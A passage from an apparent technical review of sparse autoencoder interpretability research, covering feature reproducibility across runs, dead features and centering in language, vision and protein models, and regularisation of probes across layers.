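| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.5% | 39.5% | 63.2% | 73.1% | 66.2% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 20.0% | 6.0% | 52.8% | 69.4% | 62.9% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 20.0% | 4.0% | 55.5% | 71.6% | 62.4% |
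| Pythia-160M | 22.5% | 13.0% | 48.5% | 63.8% | 49.0% |
| Pythia-70M | 30.0% | 47.5% | 58.3% | 62.3% | 47.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 100.0% | 87.0% | 83.3% | 81.0% | 58.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 97.5% | 92.0% | 90.2% | 84.4% | 58.1% |

In GPT-2, about 47 of the 50 most important features have no counterpart in another training run, compared with about 27 of 50 features picked at random. This problem is limited to the top of the ranking. By the 300th feature, the share of features with a counterpart is above the dictionary average in every model, and across all features importance and reproducibility have a weak positive correlation (0.11 to 0.19).

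*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict this. They trained 96 SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2 and removed random groups of features. Removing features that recur in nearly every run did far more harm than removing four times as many that recur in almost none. But removing random groups tells us little about the features ranked most important. Their SAEs also left about 11% of the variance unexplained, compared with 0.4% for Delisle and Tan's GPT-2 SAEs, which suggests that PC1 held a much smaller share of the variance in Gerasimov and colleagues' data.

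### How several features rebuild one direction

Take three directions at right angles, with PC1 as the first, and an activation of $(10, 0, 0)$. An SAE can rebuild it from a single feature that points along PC1. It can also use two features that only partly align with PC1:

$$(5, 12, 0) + (5, -12, 0) = (10, 0, 0)$$

The parts outside PC1 cancel. A run with another seed might learn $(5, 0, 12)$ and $(5, 0, -12)$ instead. All three solutions are exact, and TopK treats them equally as long as two features fit within its limit of 64. The cosine between a feature from one pair and a feature from the other is $25/169 \approx 0.15$, so the two runs share no features by the 0.7 criterion.

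Now remove the second feature of the first pair. The reconstruction becomes $(5, 12, 0)$. It has lost half of PC1, but the bigger error is the 12 units in a direction where the activation had nothing. The next block normalizes its input and so depends on direction, which has turned by 67 degrees. In general, if two such features lie at an angle $\theta$ to PC1 and together rebuild a length $a$, removing one leaves a squared error of

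$$\frac{a^2}{4\cos^2\theta},$$

which grows without limit as the features approach a right angle with PC1. A feature can therefore do enormous damage when removed even though the SAE could have managed without it.

Delisle and Tan prove that infinitely many exact solutions exist for an activation with nothing outside PC1. Real activations have other content, so they checked whether trained SAEs behave like the example. They grouped features by alignment, the squared cosine between a feature's decoder direction and PC1 (0.15 for the features above). Features with almost no alignment recur across runs at the ordinary dictionary rate. Above an alignment of 0.01 or 0.03, depending on the model, the rate drops to between 0 and 2.6%. These partly aligned features, which Delisle and Tan call "tiles", number 38 to 106 per model. They make up about 1% of the features in use but account for 2 to 66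 times their proportional share of total importance. Features with an alignment of at least 0.6 recur in every run, but five of the ten models have none and no model has more than two.

### Separating the two parts of a feature

If real features behave like the example, most of the damage should come from the part of a tile outside PC1. Delisle and Tan tested this by splitting each top-50 feature's contribution into its PC1 part and the remainder, then removing one part at a time. In GPT-2, the damage from removing whole features one by one added up to 4.83 nats, compared with 4.71 for removing only the parts outside PC1 and 0.06 for removing only the PC1 parts. Removing the parts outside PC1 reproduced 88–100% of the whole-feature damage in GPT-2, Qwen and two Pythia models, and 71% in Llama-3.1-8B.

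This test alone can't establish cancellation, because an ordinary feature at right angles to PC1 would give the same result. The top features in both Gemma models also give it, at about 106%. Removing features together is more informative. When Delisle and Tan removed Qwen's top 50 features one at a time, removing the parts outside PC1 did a total of 5.07 nats of damage, and removing the PC1 parts did 0.28. When they removed all 50 at once, the parts outside PC1 accounted for only 1.98 nats and the PC1 parts for 4.43. (They ran the joint removal in bf16 because it overflowed in fp16.) We would expect this pattern if the parts outside PC1 largely cancel within the group.

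They also measured the cancellation directly by dividing the sum of the squared lengths of the parts outside PC1 by the squared length of their sum. This ratio was just under 1 for random sets of features, but for PC1-aligned features it ranged from 1.9 in Gemma-2-9B to 457 in Qwen.

### Penalising large activations

If TopK leaves the choice open because it limits only the number of active features, penalizing their strength should narrow the choice. With decoder directions of length 1, the single aligned feature in the example needs an activation of 10, while each pair needs a total of $13 + 13 = 26$. Delisle and Tan added the penalty $\beta\sum_j|z_j|$ to TopK training on GPT-2. As $\beta$ rose from 0 to 0.03, 0.1 and 0.3, sharing in the top 50 rose from 6.4% to 14.8%, 52.1% and 94.9%. L0 stayed above 63, and content FVU stayed at 13.9%.

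With the penalty, the number of features with an alignment between 0.01 and 0.3 rose from 65 to 1,307 per run, so the penalty did not simply replace the tiles with one aligned feature. These partly aligned features still made up 73% of the top 50, but 72% of them now recurred, compared with 3% before. The penalty evidently makes different runs learn similar partly aligned features. It can also be too strong. In another series of GPT-2 runs, with clipped gradients, $\beta = 0.3$ left almost no features active, with an L0 of 0.05.

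Initializing one feature along PC1 and then training as usual had a similar effect on the ranking. Top-50 sharing in GPT-2 rose from 5.5% to 68%, and the median number of tiles fell from 65 to 1. But reconstruction got worse, with content FVU rising from 14.9% to 16.5%.

SAE types differ in how much they penalise strength. JumpReLU switches a feature off below a threshold, which Delisle and Tan set on a schedule. Gated SAEs use one set of parameters to determine whether a feature is active and a partly separate set to determine its strength. The table shows top-50 sharing for each type. Its TopK figures differ somewhat from those above because this comparison ranked only the 1,500 features with the most activation.

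| Model | TopK | BatchTopK | JumpReLU | Gated | ReLU with L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 6.0% | 33.0% | 32.0% | 47.0% | 97.0% |
| GPT-2 | 5.5% | 17.5% | 11.5% | 11.0% | 100.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56.0% | 62.0% | 61.0% | 99.0% | 97.0% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 10.0% | 14.0% | 12.0% | 86.0% | 98.5% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 10.0% | 18.0% | 26.0% | 15.0% | 97.0% |
| Pythia-160M | 9.0% | 9.5% | 14.5% | 87.0% | 96.5% |
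| Gemma-2-2B | 80.5% | 72.5% | 76.0% | 79.0% | 97.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 90.0% | 90.0% | 75.0% | 63.0% | 95.0% |

The L1 penalty is the same sum of activation strengths, and only the SAEs that apply it directly to the features score above 94% everywhere. Gated SAEs penalise the gate instead, so the penalty doesn't affect the parameters that only set strength. When Delisle and Tan added a penalty on the strengths of GPT-2's Gated features, sharing rose from 11% to 98%. The Gated column is also fragile, since raising the gate penalty from 7 to 8 on Pythia-6.9B lifted sharing from 15% to 77%, and one of the Qwen runs failed to train properly.

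### Removing PC1 or the features aligned with it

PC1 bypass trains the SAE without PC1 and adds PC1 back afterwards, so tiles have nothing to rebuild. Another option, which avoids retraining, is to keep the existing SAE and exclude from the ranking every feature with an alignment of at least 0.01. These make up 0.7–3.9% of the features in use.

| Model | Top 50, standard | Top 50, aligned features excluded | Top 50, bypass | Whole dictionary, bypass |
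|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 6.0% | 95.0% | 99.5% | 61.4% |
| GPT-2 | 5.5% | 77.5% | 73.0% | 44.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.5% | 90.5% | 94.5% | 68.0% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 6.0% | 90.0% | 92.0% | 58.7% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4.0% | 96.0% | 95.5% | 61.1% |
| Pythia-160M | 13.0% | 87.0% | 83.0% | 46.5% |
| Pythia-70M | 47.5% | 81.5% | 81.0% | 45.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 87.0% | 96.0% | 93.5% | 62.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 92.0% | 92.0% | 94.5% | 60.6% |

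Exclusion works about as well as retraining, but the features it leaves each matter much less. In GPT-2, the average damage per top-50 feature falls from 0.097 to 0.013 nats. The experiments above show that the damage depends on how one particular run happened to divide up PC1, so the objection that exclusion throws away the most important features largely fails.

An even simpler change for GPT-2 is to leave the first position of each passage out of the loss used for ranking. This raised the sharing of top-50 features across runs from 5.5% to 70%, with no change to the SAE. It is less likely to work in models such as Qwen, which also have massive activations at later tokens.

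Removing principal components beyond the first increases sharing little further. In Pythia-160M, top-50 sharing rose from 4% to 86% when Delisle and Tan removed PC1, and stayed between 74% and 90% when they removed up to 50 components. The effect of removing PC1 also depends on the layer. At the last block of Pythia-1.4B, where PC1 accounts for only 11% of the variance, sharing was already 96% and bypass lowered it to 92%.

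Crosscoders have the same problem. A crosscoder learns one dictionary for two sets of activations, such as those from two layers or two training checkpoints, so that researchers can compare them. On four pairs of activations from Pythia-1.4B, standard crosscoders from different training runs shared 3–4% of their top 50 features, ranked by effect on reconstruction. Bypassing PC1 in both inputs raised the overlap to 83–93%, while bypassing a random direction gave 1–3%.

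None of this fully explains Paulo and Belrose's original finding. In the language models, training runs share between 44% and 68% of the whole dictionary's features with or without bypass, and there are too few tiles to account for the rest. In the vision model DINOv2, bypass lowered the shared portion from 29% to 17%.

### Other ways of measuring importance

Besides setting a feature to zero, Delisle and Tan removed features by replacing each one's activation with its average or with random draws from its own activations, either at every token or only where it fires. They also multiplied the activation by the gradient of the loss, a fast approximation to removal. The table shows top-50 sharing for standard TopK SAEs under each measure.

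| Measure of importance | GPT-2 | Pythia-1.4B | Qwen-2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set to zero | 5.5% | 6.0% | 6.0% | 92.0% |
| Set to average | 4.0% | 2.0% | 6.0% | 95.0% |
| Random draw at every token | 4.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 92.5% |
| Random draw only where active | 83.0% | 27.5% | 52.0% | 92.5% |
| Gradient times activation | 12.5% | 6.0% | 0.0% | 16.0% |

Drawing random values only where the feature is active removes the problem in GPT-2 but not in Pythia-1.4B. A likely reason is that GPT-2's massive activations hardly vary, so a tile's replacement value is close to the original and the cancellation still occurs. Gemma-2-9B appears unaffected except under a gradient-based measure, where its top-50 sharing drops to 16%, far below its dictionary rate of 58%. The claim that Gemma-2 models escape the problem therefore holds for removal but not for every measure in use.

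### Whether the corrected lists are more useful

A feature can recur in every run and still be useless, so Delisle and Tan ran three practical checks. The first was text classification, where bypass barely changed accuracy. The classifiers choose features by how well they predict the label, so they would rarely have picked tiles anyway.

In the automated interpretability test, one language model wrote a description of each feature and another used it to predict where the feature fires. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For the 100 most important features of Pythia-1.4B, bypass raised the score from 0.55 to 0.73, or from 0.67 to 0.74 when the two language models swapped roles. Scores also rose in GPT-2, Qwen and the other two Pythia models tested, but fell in Llama-3.1-8B (from 0.84 to 0.74 before the swap) and Gemma-2-2B. The gains partly reflect an easy test, which contrasted a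 feature's active passages with random inactive ones. When the random passages were replaced with inactive passages where a similar feature fired, GPT-2 and Qwen gained nothing in one of the two role assignments.

The third check was steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by editing its features. Delisle and Tan chose five features from each top 50 and tried to make the model switch between "is" and "are" by replacing their values with those from a sentence whose subject had a different grammatical number. An edit counted as a success only if a matching edit, using values from a sentence with a different non-subject noun, did not change the verb.

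| Model | Standard top 50 | Aligned features excluded | Bypass |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0% | 9.0% | 7.1% |
| Pythia-160M | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0% | 31.9% | 37.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0% | 4.2% | 2.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 64.8% | 64.8% | 64.1% |

The standard lists for the four PC1-dominated models contained nothing useful for this task. The corrected lists did better in three of the models, but success was still low in GPT-2 and Qwen. Doubling the strength of the edit raised success with the excluded-feature lists to 49% in GPT-2 and 47% in Qwen, while success with the standard lists stayed below 1%. On a second task, choosing which of two people receives something, no model exceeded 13% with any list.

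### Published comparisons of SAE types

Paulo and Belrose reported that ReLU and Gated SAEs with an L1 penalty share more features across runs than TopK SAEs. Delisle and Tan trained ReLU and TopK SAEs with five seeds on eight models and also found that ReLU SAEs share more features over the whole dictionary, by 14 to 29 percentage points with standard training and 12 to 38 points with bypass. For the top 50 features in the six PC1-dominated models, however, bypass reduces ReLU's lead from 39–93 points to 3–20. Most of the apparent difference in how reliably the two types find important features therefore comes from how they reconstruct PC1.

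BatchTopK's lead over TopK is less robust. With standard training, BatchTopK had higher top-50 sharing in GPT-2, Qwen and three Pythia models, but the order reversed under the bypass correction in GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia-160M. In GPT-2, for example, top-50 sharing was 15.9% for BatchTopK and 5.8% for TopK with standard training, compared with 70.0% and 79.1% under bypass.

Song and colleagues found the opposite ranking to Paulo and Belrose, with TopK and BatchTopK the most consistent of seven SAE types on Pythia-160M. PC1 is unlikely to explain the disagreement, because Delisle and Tan found ReLU ahead on the same model, at a nearby layer, both with and without PC1. The scoring differs more. Song and colleagues averaged the cosine over every matched pair, including features that almost never fire, which were common in their standard ReLU SAE. They also tuned each type to maximise its consistency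 score, whereas Delisle and Tan aimed for a similar L0. Nobody has rerun the seven-way ranking with PC1 removed.

*Beyond SAEs* (2026) presents a newer method that finds the best sparse code for each activation separately during training, and reports higher consistency than existing SAEs on language and vision models. How much of that gain depends on PC1 is also untested.

SAEs with more reproducible features can be worse at reconstruction. In Gerasimov and colleagues' GPT-2 comparison, 81% of ReLU features recurred in at least 95% of other runs, against 52% of TopK features at a similar L0. But the ReLU SAE explained 83% of the variance, and the TopK SAE explained 89%. The two variance figures are fairly safe to compare because they come from the same layer.

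## Unused features in language, vision and protein models

Some SAE features, called dead features, never activate, so they can't appear in any ranking. Their share varies widely between models. When Simon and colleagues trained the same kind of TopK SAE on language, vision, protein and genomic models, almost no features were dead on GPT-2, but 72% were dead on AlphaFold3. They found that 50 to 95% of features were unused on many biology and vision networks.

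The share of dead features varies as much within a single model as it does between models. In ESM3, a protein language model, it is over 80% in early layers and under 20% in later ones, with identical SAE settings. Simon and colleagues trace most of this variation to the mean offset, the average activation vector that all tokens share. The difference between models therefore doesn't necessarily mean that AlphaFold3 has fewer concepts or stores them in a form that an SAE can't pick out.

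Most of their SAEs had 8,192 features, with 64 active per token. They tried several learning rates for each model and kept the run with the lowest reconstruction error. A feature counted as dead if it never activated on 100,000 tokens from outside the training data.

### A constant shift in each feature's input

Most of the dead features are dead before training starts. In a new SAE, each feature's encoder vector $w_i$ has length 1 and points in a random direction, and the biases are zero. The feature's input to ReLU is then $w_i\cdot x$, which splits into two parts:

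$$w_i\cdot x = \underbrace{w_i\cdot\mu}_{\text{shift}} + \underbrace{w_i\cdot(x-\mu)}_{\text{signal}}$$

The shift depends on the average activation $\mu$ and is the same for every token. Only the signal depends on what the token is.

Suppose one coordinate is 1,000 at every token and the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. A feature with a weight of 0.01 on the large coordinate has a shift of +10, while its signal has a standard deviation of about 1, so it is active on every token. With a weight of −0.01, the shift is −10 and the feature never activates. Weights of this size are not unusual, since a random unit vector in 4,096 dimensions has entries with a magnitude of about 0.016.

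### The share of features that start out dead

The shift roughly follows a bell curve across features, with a standard deviation of $\lVert\mu\rVert/\sqrt d$. The signal has a standard deviation of about $\lVert\sigma\rVert/\sqrt d$ across tokens, where $\sigma$ is the vector of each dimension's standard deviation. The severity $\gamma = \lVert\mu\rVert/\lVert\sigma\rVert$ is the ratio of the first standard deviation to the second.

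Over $N$ tokens, a bell-shaped signal reaches a maximum of about $C$ standard deviations, with $C = \Phi^{-1}(1-1/N)$. Here $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$. For 100,000 tokens, $C$ is 4.26. If a feature's shift is more negative than $-C\lVert\sigma\rVert/\sqrt d$, no token is likely to lift it above zero. The share of such features is

$$P(\text{dead by ReLU}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right).$$

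The number of dimensions cancels, so the formula applies equally to AlphaFold3, with 384 dimensions, and Evo1, a genomic model with 4,096.

A TopK SAE can also kill features whose input is positive. To activate, a feature must rank among the top $k$ of all $n$ features on at least one token. When the offset is severe, the features with the largest shifts win on nearly every token and the rest never get a turn. The share of features that never reach the top $k$ is approximately

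$$P(\text{dead under TopK}) \approx \Phi\!\left(t_k-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right), \qquad t_k=\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\frac{k}{n}\right).$$

$t_k$ is 2.42 when $k=64$ and $n=8{,}192$. This share includes the features that never get above zero. The approximation is close only when $\gamma$ is above about 3, so the table has no TopK figure for a severity of 1.

| Severity $\gamma$ | Never above zero | Never in the top 64 of 8,192 |
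|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% | – |
| 5 | 20% | 94% |
| 15 | 39% | 98% |
| No limit | 50% | 99.2% |

The first column of percentages levels off at 50% because half of all random directions point away from the mean. AlphaFold3 has a severity of about 15, and 98% of its features were in fact dead at the start.

### The test on 454 layers

Simon and colleagues first tested the formulas on artificial activations with a single large coordinate. The number of dead features always rose with $\gamma$, whether the researchers raised the mean or reduced the variation around it.

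They then measured severity and initial dead rates for 454 model-layer pairs from 19 models. The rank correlation was 0.82 for features that never got above zero and 0.89 for those that TopK never selected. Layers of the same model resemble each other, so the 454 pairs amount to far fewer independent tests, but the correlation held both within and between model families.

The ReLU formula predicts too many dead features when the signal has heavy tails. In layer 29 of ESM3, the largest signal was typically 8 standard deviations instead of 4.3, so occasional tokens activated features predicted to be dead. In the layers of ESM3 and ESM2-650M where this mattered most, the share of dead features was 5 to 15% below the prediction.

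The severity measure depends on normalization. Differences in length between token vectors inflate $\sigma$, which makes the offset look milder than it is. They can't affect which features are dead at the start, because rescaling a token's vector doesn't change which features rank highest on it. Simon and colleagues therefore normalize each token before computing $\gamma$. In the vision transformer DINOv3-7B, normalization raised $\gamma$ by a median factor of 5.3, and by up to 16.9 in individual layers. Without normalization, the correlation between severity and dead features in that model was −0.61, so offsets tended to look milder in layers with more dead features.

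### Why training repairs this slowly

An SAE has a bias that could learn the mean, so training should eventually remove the shift. Simon and colleagues studied how long this takes, again on artificial activations. Most of the features that had been kept out of the top $k$ revived within about 200,000 steps. The features that had filled the top $k$ shrank once they had learned to reconstruct the mean, which made room for others.

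Features stuck below zero took much longer to revive. They receive no training gradient of their own, so they can revive only if the bias moves. When the researchers froze the bias, these features never revived. With normal training, the bias covered about 99% of the distance to the mean within 200,000 steps at severities up to 5. In 2 million steps, it covered about 90% at a severity of 20 but only 50 to 70% at 30 or more, where 75 to 90% of features were still dead at the end.

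The bias learns slowly because its effect doesn't grow with the size of the activations. Suppose a coordinate has a mean of 1,000 and each step changes every parameter by 0.001. The bias needs a million steps to reach 1,000, while one step on an encoder weight changes a feature's input by 1. Active features therefore learn the mean first, which leaves little error to train the bias. When Simon and colleagues trained the bias alone at a severity of 20, it covered 99% of the distance to the mean in about 120,000 steps. When they trained the features too, it covered only 87% in a million steps.

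Activation scale affects recovery even though it cancels out of $\gamma$. AlphaFold3 and layer 9 of ESM3 both have a severity of about 15, and both started with about 98% of features dead. But AlphaFold3's mean vector has a length of about 80,000, while ESM3's has a length of about 500. After the same amount of training, 98% of features were still dead on AlphaFold3, compared with 83% on ESM3.

Many researchers add an auxiliary loss called AuxK, which trains dead features to reconstruct the error that the active ones leave behind. AuxK can prevent new deaths, but it applies ReLU first, so features already stuck below zero get no gradient from it either, and it doesn't make the bias learn faster. New deaths occur when the features that had captured the mean shrink and some of them get stuck below zero. At a severity of 20, AuxK prevented nearly all of these deaths, which otherwise cancelled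 about half of the TopK revivals. At 30 or more, it could no longer prevent them, and most of the stuck features had been dead from the start.

### Starting from the average activation

Centering removes the shift at the start of training. Simon and colleagues do this by initializing the SAE's bias to the center of the activations. This cut the share of initially dead features from 83% to nearly zero on ESM3 and from 98% to under 5% on AlphaFold3. In layer 24 of ESM3, about 75% of features were dead at the end of ordinary training and about 25% with AuxK, while the share in the centered SAE stayed near zero throughout. Centering changed little on GPT-2 and Pythia, where few features were dead already.

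The revived features were also useful. Simon and colleagues took 187 concepts from Swiss-Prot, a database of annotated proteins, and counted how many an SAE on ESM3 captured. They counted a concept as captured if a single feature predicted it with an F1 score above 0.7. F1 combines the rates of false alarms and misses and has a maximum of 1.

| Features in the SAE | Concepts captured, uncentered | Concepts captured, centered |
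|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 61 | 100 |
| 4,096 | 69 | 121 |
| 8,192 | 73 | 127 |

The smallest centered SAE captured more concepts than an uncentered one four times its size. These counts come from one layer of one model and cover 187 concepts that features of an older protein model had already predicted at least moderately well. On artificial data with known features, the average cosine similarity between each true feature and its closest match rose from 0.38 to 0.97.

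A low dead rate alone doesn't guarantee this improvement. Normalizing each token's length also reduced dead features in the ESM3 SAE to about 20%, but that SAE captured fewer concepts than the uncentered baseline.

Centering on the average can leave more features dead if a few tokens have enormous norms, because those tokens pull the average away from most activations. Such tokens distorted the average in four of the 19 models, and in three of those four, subtracting it left more features dead than not centering. The geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the activations, is much less sensitive to extreme tokens. The next table shows dead features at initialization, at the layer of each model where the choice of center mattered most.

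| Model and layer | No centering | Average subtracted | Geometric median subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3-B, layer 3 | 57.6% | 91.7% | 0.0% |
| DINOv3-7B, layer 4 | 87.6% | 59.0% | 2.3% |
| ModernBERT, layer 16 | 55.1% | 89.0% | 0.0% |
| ModernBERT-Large, layer 20 | 34.5% | 88.3% | 0.0% |

In the other 15 models, the two centres were close enough that the choice didn't matter.

Anthropic initialized the bias to the mean in an early SAE but not in later ones. *Generative modeling of intrinsically disordered protein regions by reinforcing sparse autoencoder features* (2026) initializes it to the mean and also uses AuxK. Rates of dead features are therefore hard to compare between papers with different conventions.

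OSU NLP Group's *Debugging Bird-MAE Activations* reports that about 80% of the features in SAEs for Bird-MAE, a transformer trained on birdsong, were dead from the start of SAE training. A histogram of the activations showed that dimension 296, one of 1,024, ranged from about 2,550 to 4,625, while the others mostly stayed between −10 and 10. The large values came from the first feed-forward block.

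The remedy was to record activations after the LayerNorm in front of each feed-forward block instead of from the residual stream. LayerNorm's learned weight for dimension 296 is close to zero, so the rest of the model hardly receives the outlier. Dividing each token's activation vector by its length wouldn't suppress the outlier, because dimension 296 would still dominate every vector.

### Low-rank activations

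Evo1 was the only model in which centering failed at the middle layer. Centering reduced the share of dead features at initialization from 96% to 73%, and about 58% of all features were still dead after training. Four of Evo1's 4,096 principal components hold 99% of the variance. Features aligned with those four directions have the largest inputs on nearly every token, so TopK keeps selecting them even without a mean offset.

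Whitening gives every direction the same variance, and it reduced Evo1's initial share of dead features to zero. When Simon and colleagues evened out the variances gradually, dead features declined steadily and disappeared about 60% of the way to full whitening. Rescaling each coordinate separately only reduced the share to 49%, because it leaves the coordinates correlated.

For each model, the table shows the layer with the most dead features after centering. Effective rank is computed after per-token normalization and given as a percentage of the number of dimensions. Dead rates are measured at initialization.

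| Model and layer | Effective rank | Dead, raw | Dead, centered | Dead, whitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evo1, 14 | 0.07% | 95.9% | 73.0% | 0% |
| DINOv3-7B, 1 | 0.12% | 74.6% | 23.5% | 0% |
| ESM2-3B, 1 | 1.22% | 98.1% | 25.7% | 0% |
| DINOv2-L, 1 | 1.30% | 55.8% | 2.3% | 0% |
| ESM3, 1 | 1.44% | 98.9% | 20.8% | 0% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, 4 | 1.80% | 61.4% | 0.0% | 0% |
| AlphaFold3 | 8.13% | 99.0% | 1.0% | 0% |
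| ModernBERT, 5 | 37.63% | 67.5% | 0.0% | 0% |
| GPT-2, 11 | 45.53% | 32.7% | 0.0% | 0% |

Simon and colleagues suggest that centering is not enough when the effective rank is below about 2%. But in their own figures, centering worked well on DINOv2-L and Stable Diffusion 3.5, so this rule is too strict for some models. Whitening works in every case, but it also changes which reconstruction errors the SAE is trained to reduce, and its effects on reconstruction scores are mixed.

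Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) give a related account in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*. They found that attention outputs, before the model adds them to the residual stream, have an effective rank of about 60% of their dimensions, compared with about 90% for feed-forward outputs and the residual stream. In the Llama Scope SAEs, there were more dead features for the activations with lower effective rank, which were the attention outputs at every layer and the feed-forward outputs at the last two layers.

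To reduce dead features, they initialize the SAE's features within the directions that hold most of the variance. Combining this with an optimizer that doesn't update inactive features cut dead features from 87% to below 1% in an SAE with one million features on Llama-3.1-8B's attention outputs. At the largest sizes, AuxK left fewer dead features than this initialization alone, but its reconstructions were worse, so the features it revived evidently contributed little.

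Wang and colleagues consider the causal link between low rank and dead features unresolved. Their 60% isn't comparable to the percentages in the table because they compute effective rank from unsquared singular values, which gives higher figures, and exclude tokens with extreme norms. Their method reduced Evo1's dead features only when every feature started in the same one or two directions, which defeats the purpose of a large dictionary.

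### GPT-2's dominant direction

GPT-2 has a severity $\gamma$ below 1, yet PC1 holds 97% of its activation variance in Delisle and Tan's measurements. These results are compatible because PC1's share describes how the activations vary around their average, while $\gamma$ compares the average with that variation. Delisle and Tan also kept each token's activation vector at its original length, whereas Simon and colleagues normalized the vectors to remove differences in length.

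Suppose one token in 70 has a vector of length 50 in a fixed direction, and the others have length 1 and point evenly in all directions. The rare tokens put 97% of the variance along that direction. But they add only 0.7 to the length of the mean, and the total standard deviation is about 6, so their ratio $\gamma$ is 0.12. After per-token normalization, the rare tokens account for only about 1.4% of the variance. GPT-2 behaves similarly. PC1's share of the variance falls to 3.9% when the first position is excluded, and the effective rank after normalization is high even in the layer shown in the table.

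This would also explain why GPT-2 has few dead features. TopK selects features separately for each token, so a rare token with very large activations can't displace features on other tokens. In Delisle and Tan's centered SAEs for GPT-2, 2,962 of 3,072 features were in use. In DINOv2-base, where PC1 accounts for 96% of the variance, all 6,144 features were in use. Neither paper measured both severity and PC1's share on the same activations, so this explanation is an inference.

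A dominant PC1 may still leave some features unused in other models. In Qwen-2.5-7B, 5,098 of 14,336 features were in use, and removing PC1 before training raised the number to 7,638. Delisle and Tan count a feature as in use only if it activates on at least about one token in 1,000, so many of the features they count as unused may be rare rather than dead.

### Comparisons between fields

The difference in dead features between GPT-2 and AlphaFold3 comes from where each model's average activation lies, and it disappears when the SAE is centered on that average. It is therefore not evidence that the two models represent things differently. The same is true of most of the gap between language models and the vision and protein models in the study. In ESM3, centering leaves about 21% of features dead at initialization in the first layer and fewer in every other layer, which shrinks the contrast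 between early and late layers.

Evo1's dead rate stays high after centering. This reflects a real property of the activations, their very low effective rank, but it doesn't show that the model has few concepts. Directions with little variance can still carry information, and after whitening no features start out dead.

The difference in severity also remains. Protein and vision models tend to have larger mean offsets than language models, for reasons nobody has established, but there are exceptions. In ModernBERT, a language model, two thirds of the features started out dead at one layer. DINOv3 models also vary. The Bird-MAE debugging notes use activations from one of them as their example of good behaviour, but others were among the worst in Simon and colleagues' study.

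Even centered SAEs can have many dead features if the training settings are harsh. About 80% of the features in a centered ReLU SAE on Stable Diffusion 3.5 died during training with the strongest sparsity penalty that Simon and colleagues tried. Papers also define dead features differently. Wang and colleagues call a feature dead only if it is inactive on 10 million tokens, a hundred times as many as Simon and colleagues used. Comparisons between fields therefore need the same centering, training settings and definition of a dead feature.

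Comparisons of how many features each token needs are untested. *Prisma* (2025) reports that SAEs on CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, have about 500 active features per image patch, far more than language SAEs with similar variance explained. It suggests that visual input may be inherently denser. It adds that CLIP divides an image into about 50 patches while GPT-2 handles 1,024 tokens, and that adjusting for this 20-fold difference would reduce the count to about 25. Neither count accounts for the first principal component (PC1). If PC1's share of the variance differs between the two models, equal variance explained doesn't mean equally good reconstruction, and the feature counts aren't directly comparable.

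## Probe accuracy and noise tolerance compared across layers

Training settings that suit one layer can be wrong for another when researchers train probes, too. They often add an L2 penalty to the training objective, which discourages large weights:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\ell(w\cdot x_j+b,\;y_j)+\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$$

Here $\ell$ is the prediction loss on example $j$, $y_j$ is its label and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Now multiply every activation by $c$. Dividing $w$ by $c$ gives exactly the same predictions, and the penalty becomes

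$$\lambda\left\lVert\frac{w}{c}\right\rVert^2=\frac{\lambda}{c^2}\lVert w\rVert^2.$$

Training on the rescaled activations with penalty $\lambda$ is therefore the same as training on the original ones with penalty $\lambda/c^2$. If one layer's activations are one-eighth the size of another's, roughly the difference in scale across GPT-2 XL, the same $\lambda$ acts 64 times more strongly on the layer with smaller activations.

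For probes that predict a number by least squares, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, derive the effect on each principal direction. In the notation above, a direction with variance $\sigma_v^2$ gets the weight

$$w_v=\frac{\mathrm{cov}_{vf}}{\sigma_v^2+\lambda},$$

where $\mathrm{cov}_{vf}$ is its covariance with the target. The penalty thus multiplies the unpenalized weight by $\sigma_v^2/(\sigma_v^2+\lambda)$. With $\lambda=0.01$, a direction with a variance of 1 keeps 99% of its weight. If all activations are eight times smaller, the variance is 1/64 and the same direction keeps 61%.

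The penalty changes a classifier's accuracy because it shrinks the weights unevenly. Halving all the weights and the threshold would leave every yes-or-no answer the same. But the penalty shrinks the weights on low-variance directions most, which turns the probe towards high-variance directions, and this effect is larger in a layer with small activations.

### How much the penalty matters

Too strong a penalty can greatly reduce a probe's accuracy. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) trained probes to read the state of a computation, such as the depth of nested brackets, from small sequence models. The penalty setting, $C$, multiplies the prediction loss, so a smaller $C$ means a stronger penalty. Jiang chose $C=1$ after testing the hardest case, which had 64,000 training examples and 11 classes. Setting $C=1/n$ instead lowered one layer's accuracy from 0.978 to 0.418.

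The inputs were standardized, so the drop came from the penalty alone. Making the penalty 64,000 times stronger is an extreme change, equivalent to making the activations about 250 times smaller. But a mistake of this size is easy to make, because $C=1$ adds the penalty to the summed loss and $C=1/n$ adds it to the average loss. Two papers that both report a penalty of 1 can therefore differ in the penalty's actual strength by a factor of $n$.

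Large differences between layers can withstand a wide range of penalties. Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, probed TabPFNv2, a transformer that predicts labels for rows of a table from other, labelled rows. Across 49 datasets, average probe accuracy jumped from 0.467 at layer 8 to 0.780 at layer 9. They then retrained the probes on 45 datasets with five penalties:

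| $C$ | Layer 8 | Layer 9 | Layer 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 (strongest penalty) | 0.483 | 0.804 | 0.802 |
| 0.1 | 0.481 | 0.778 | 0.795 |
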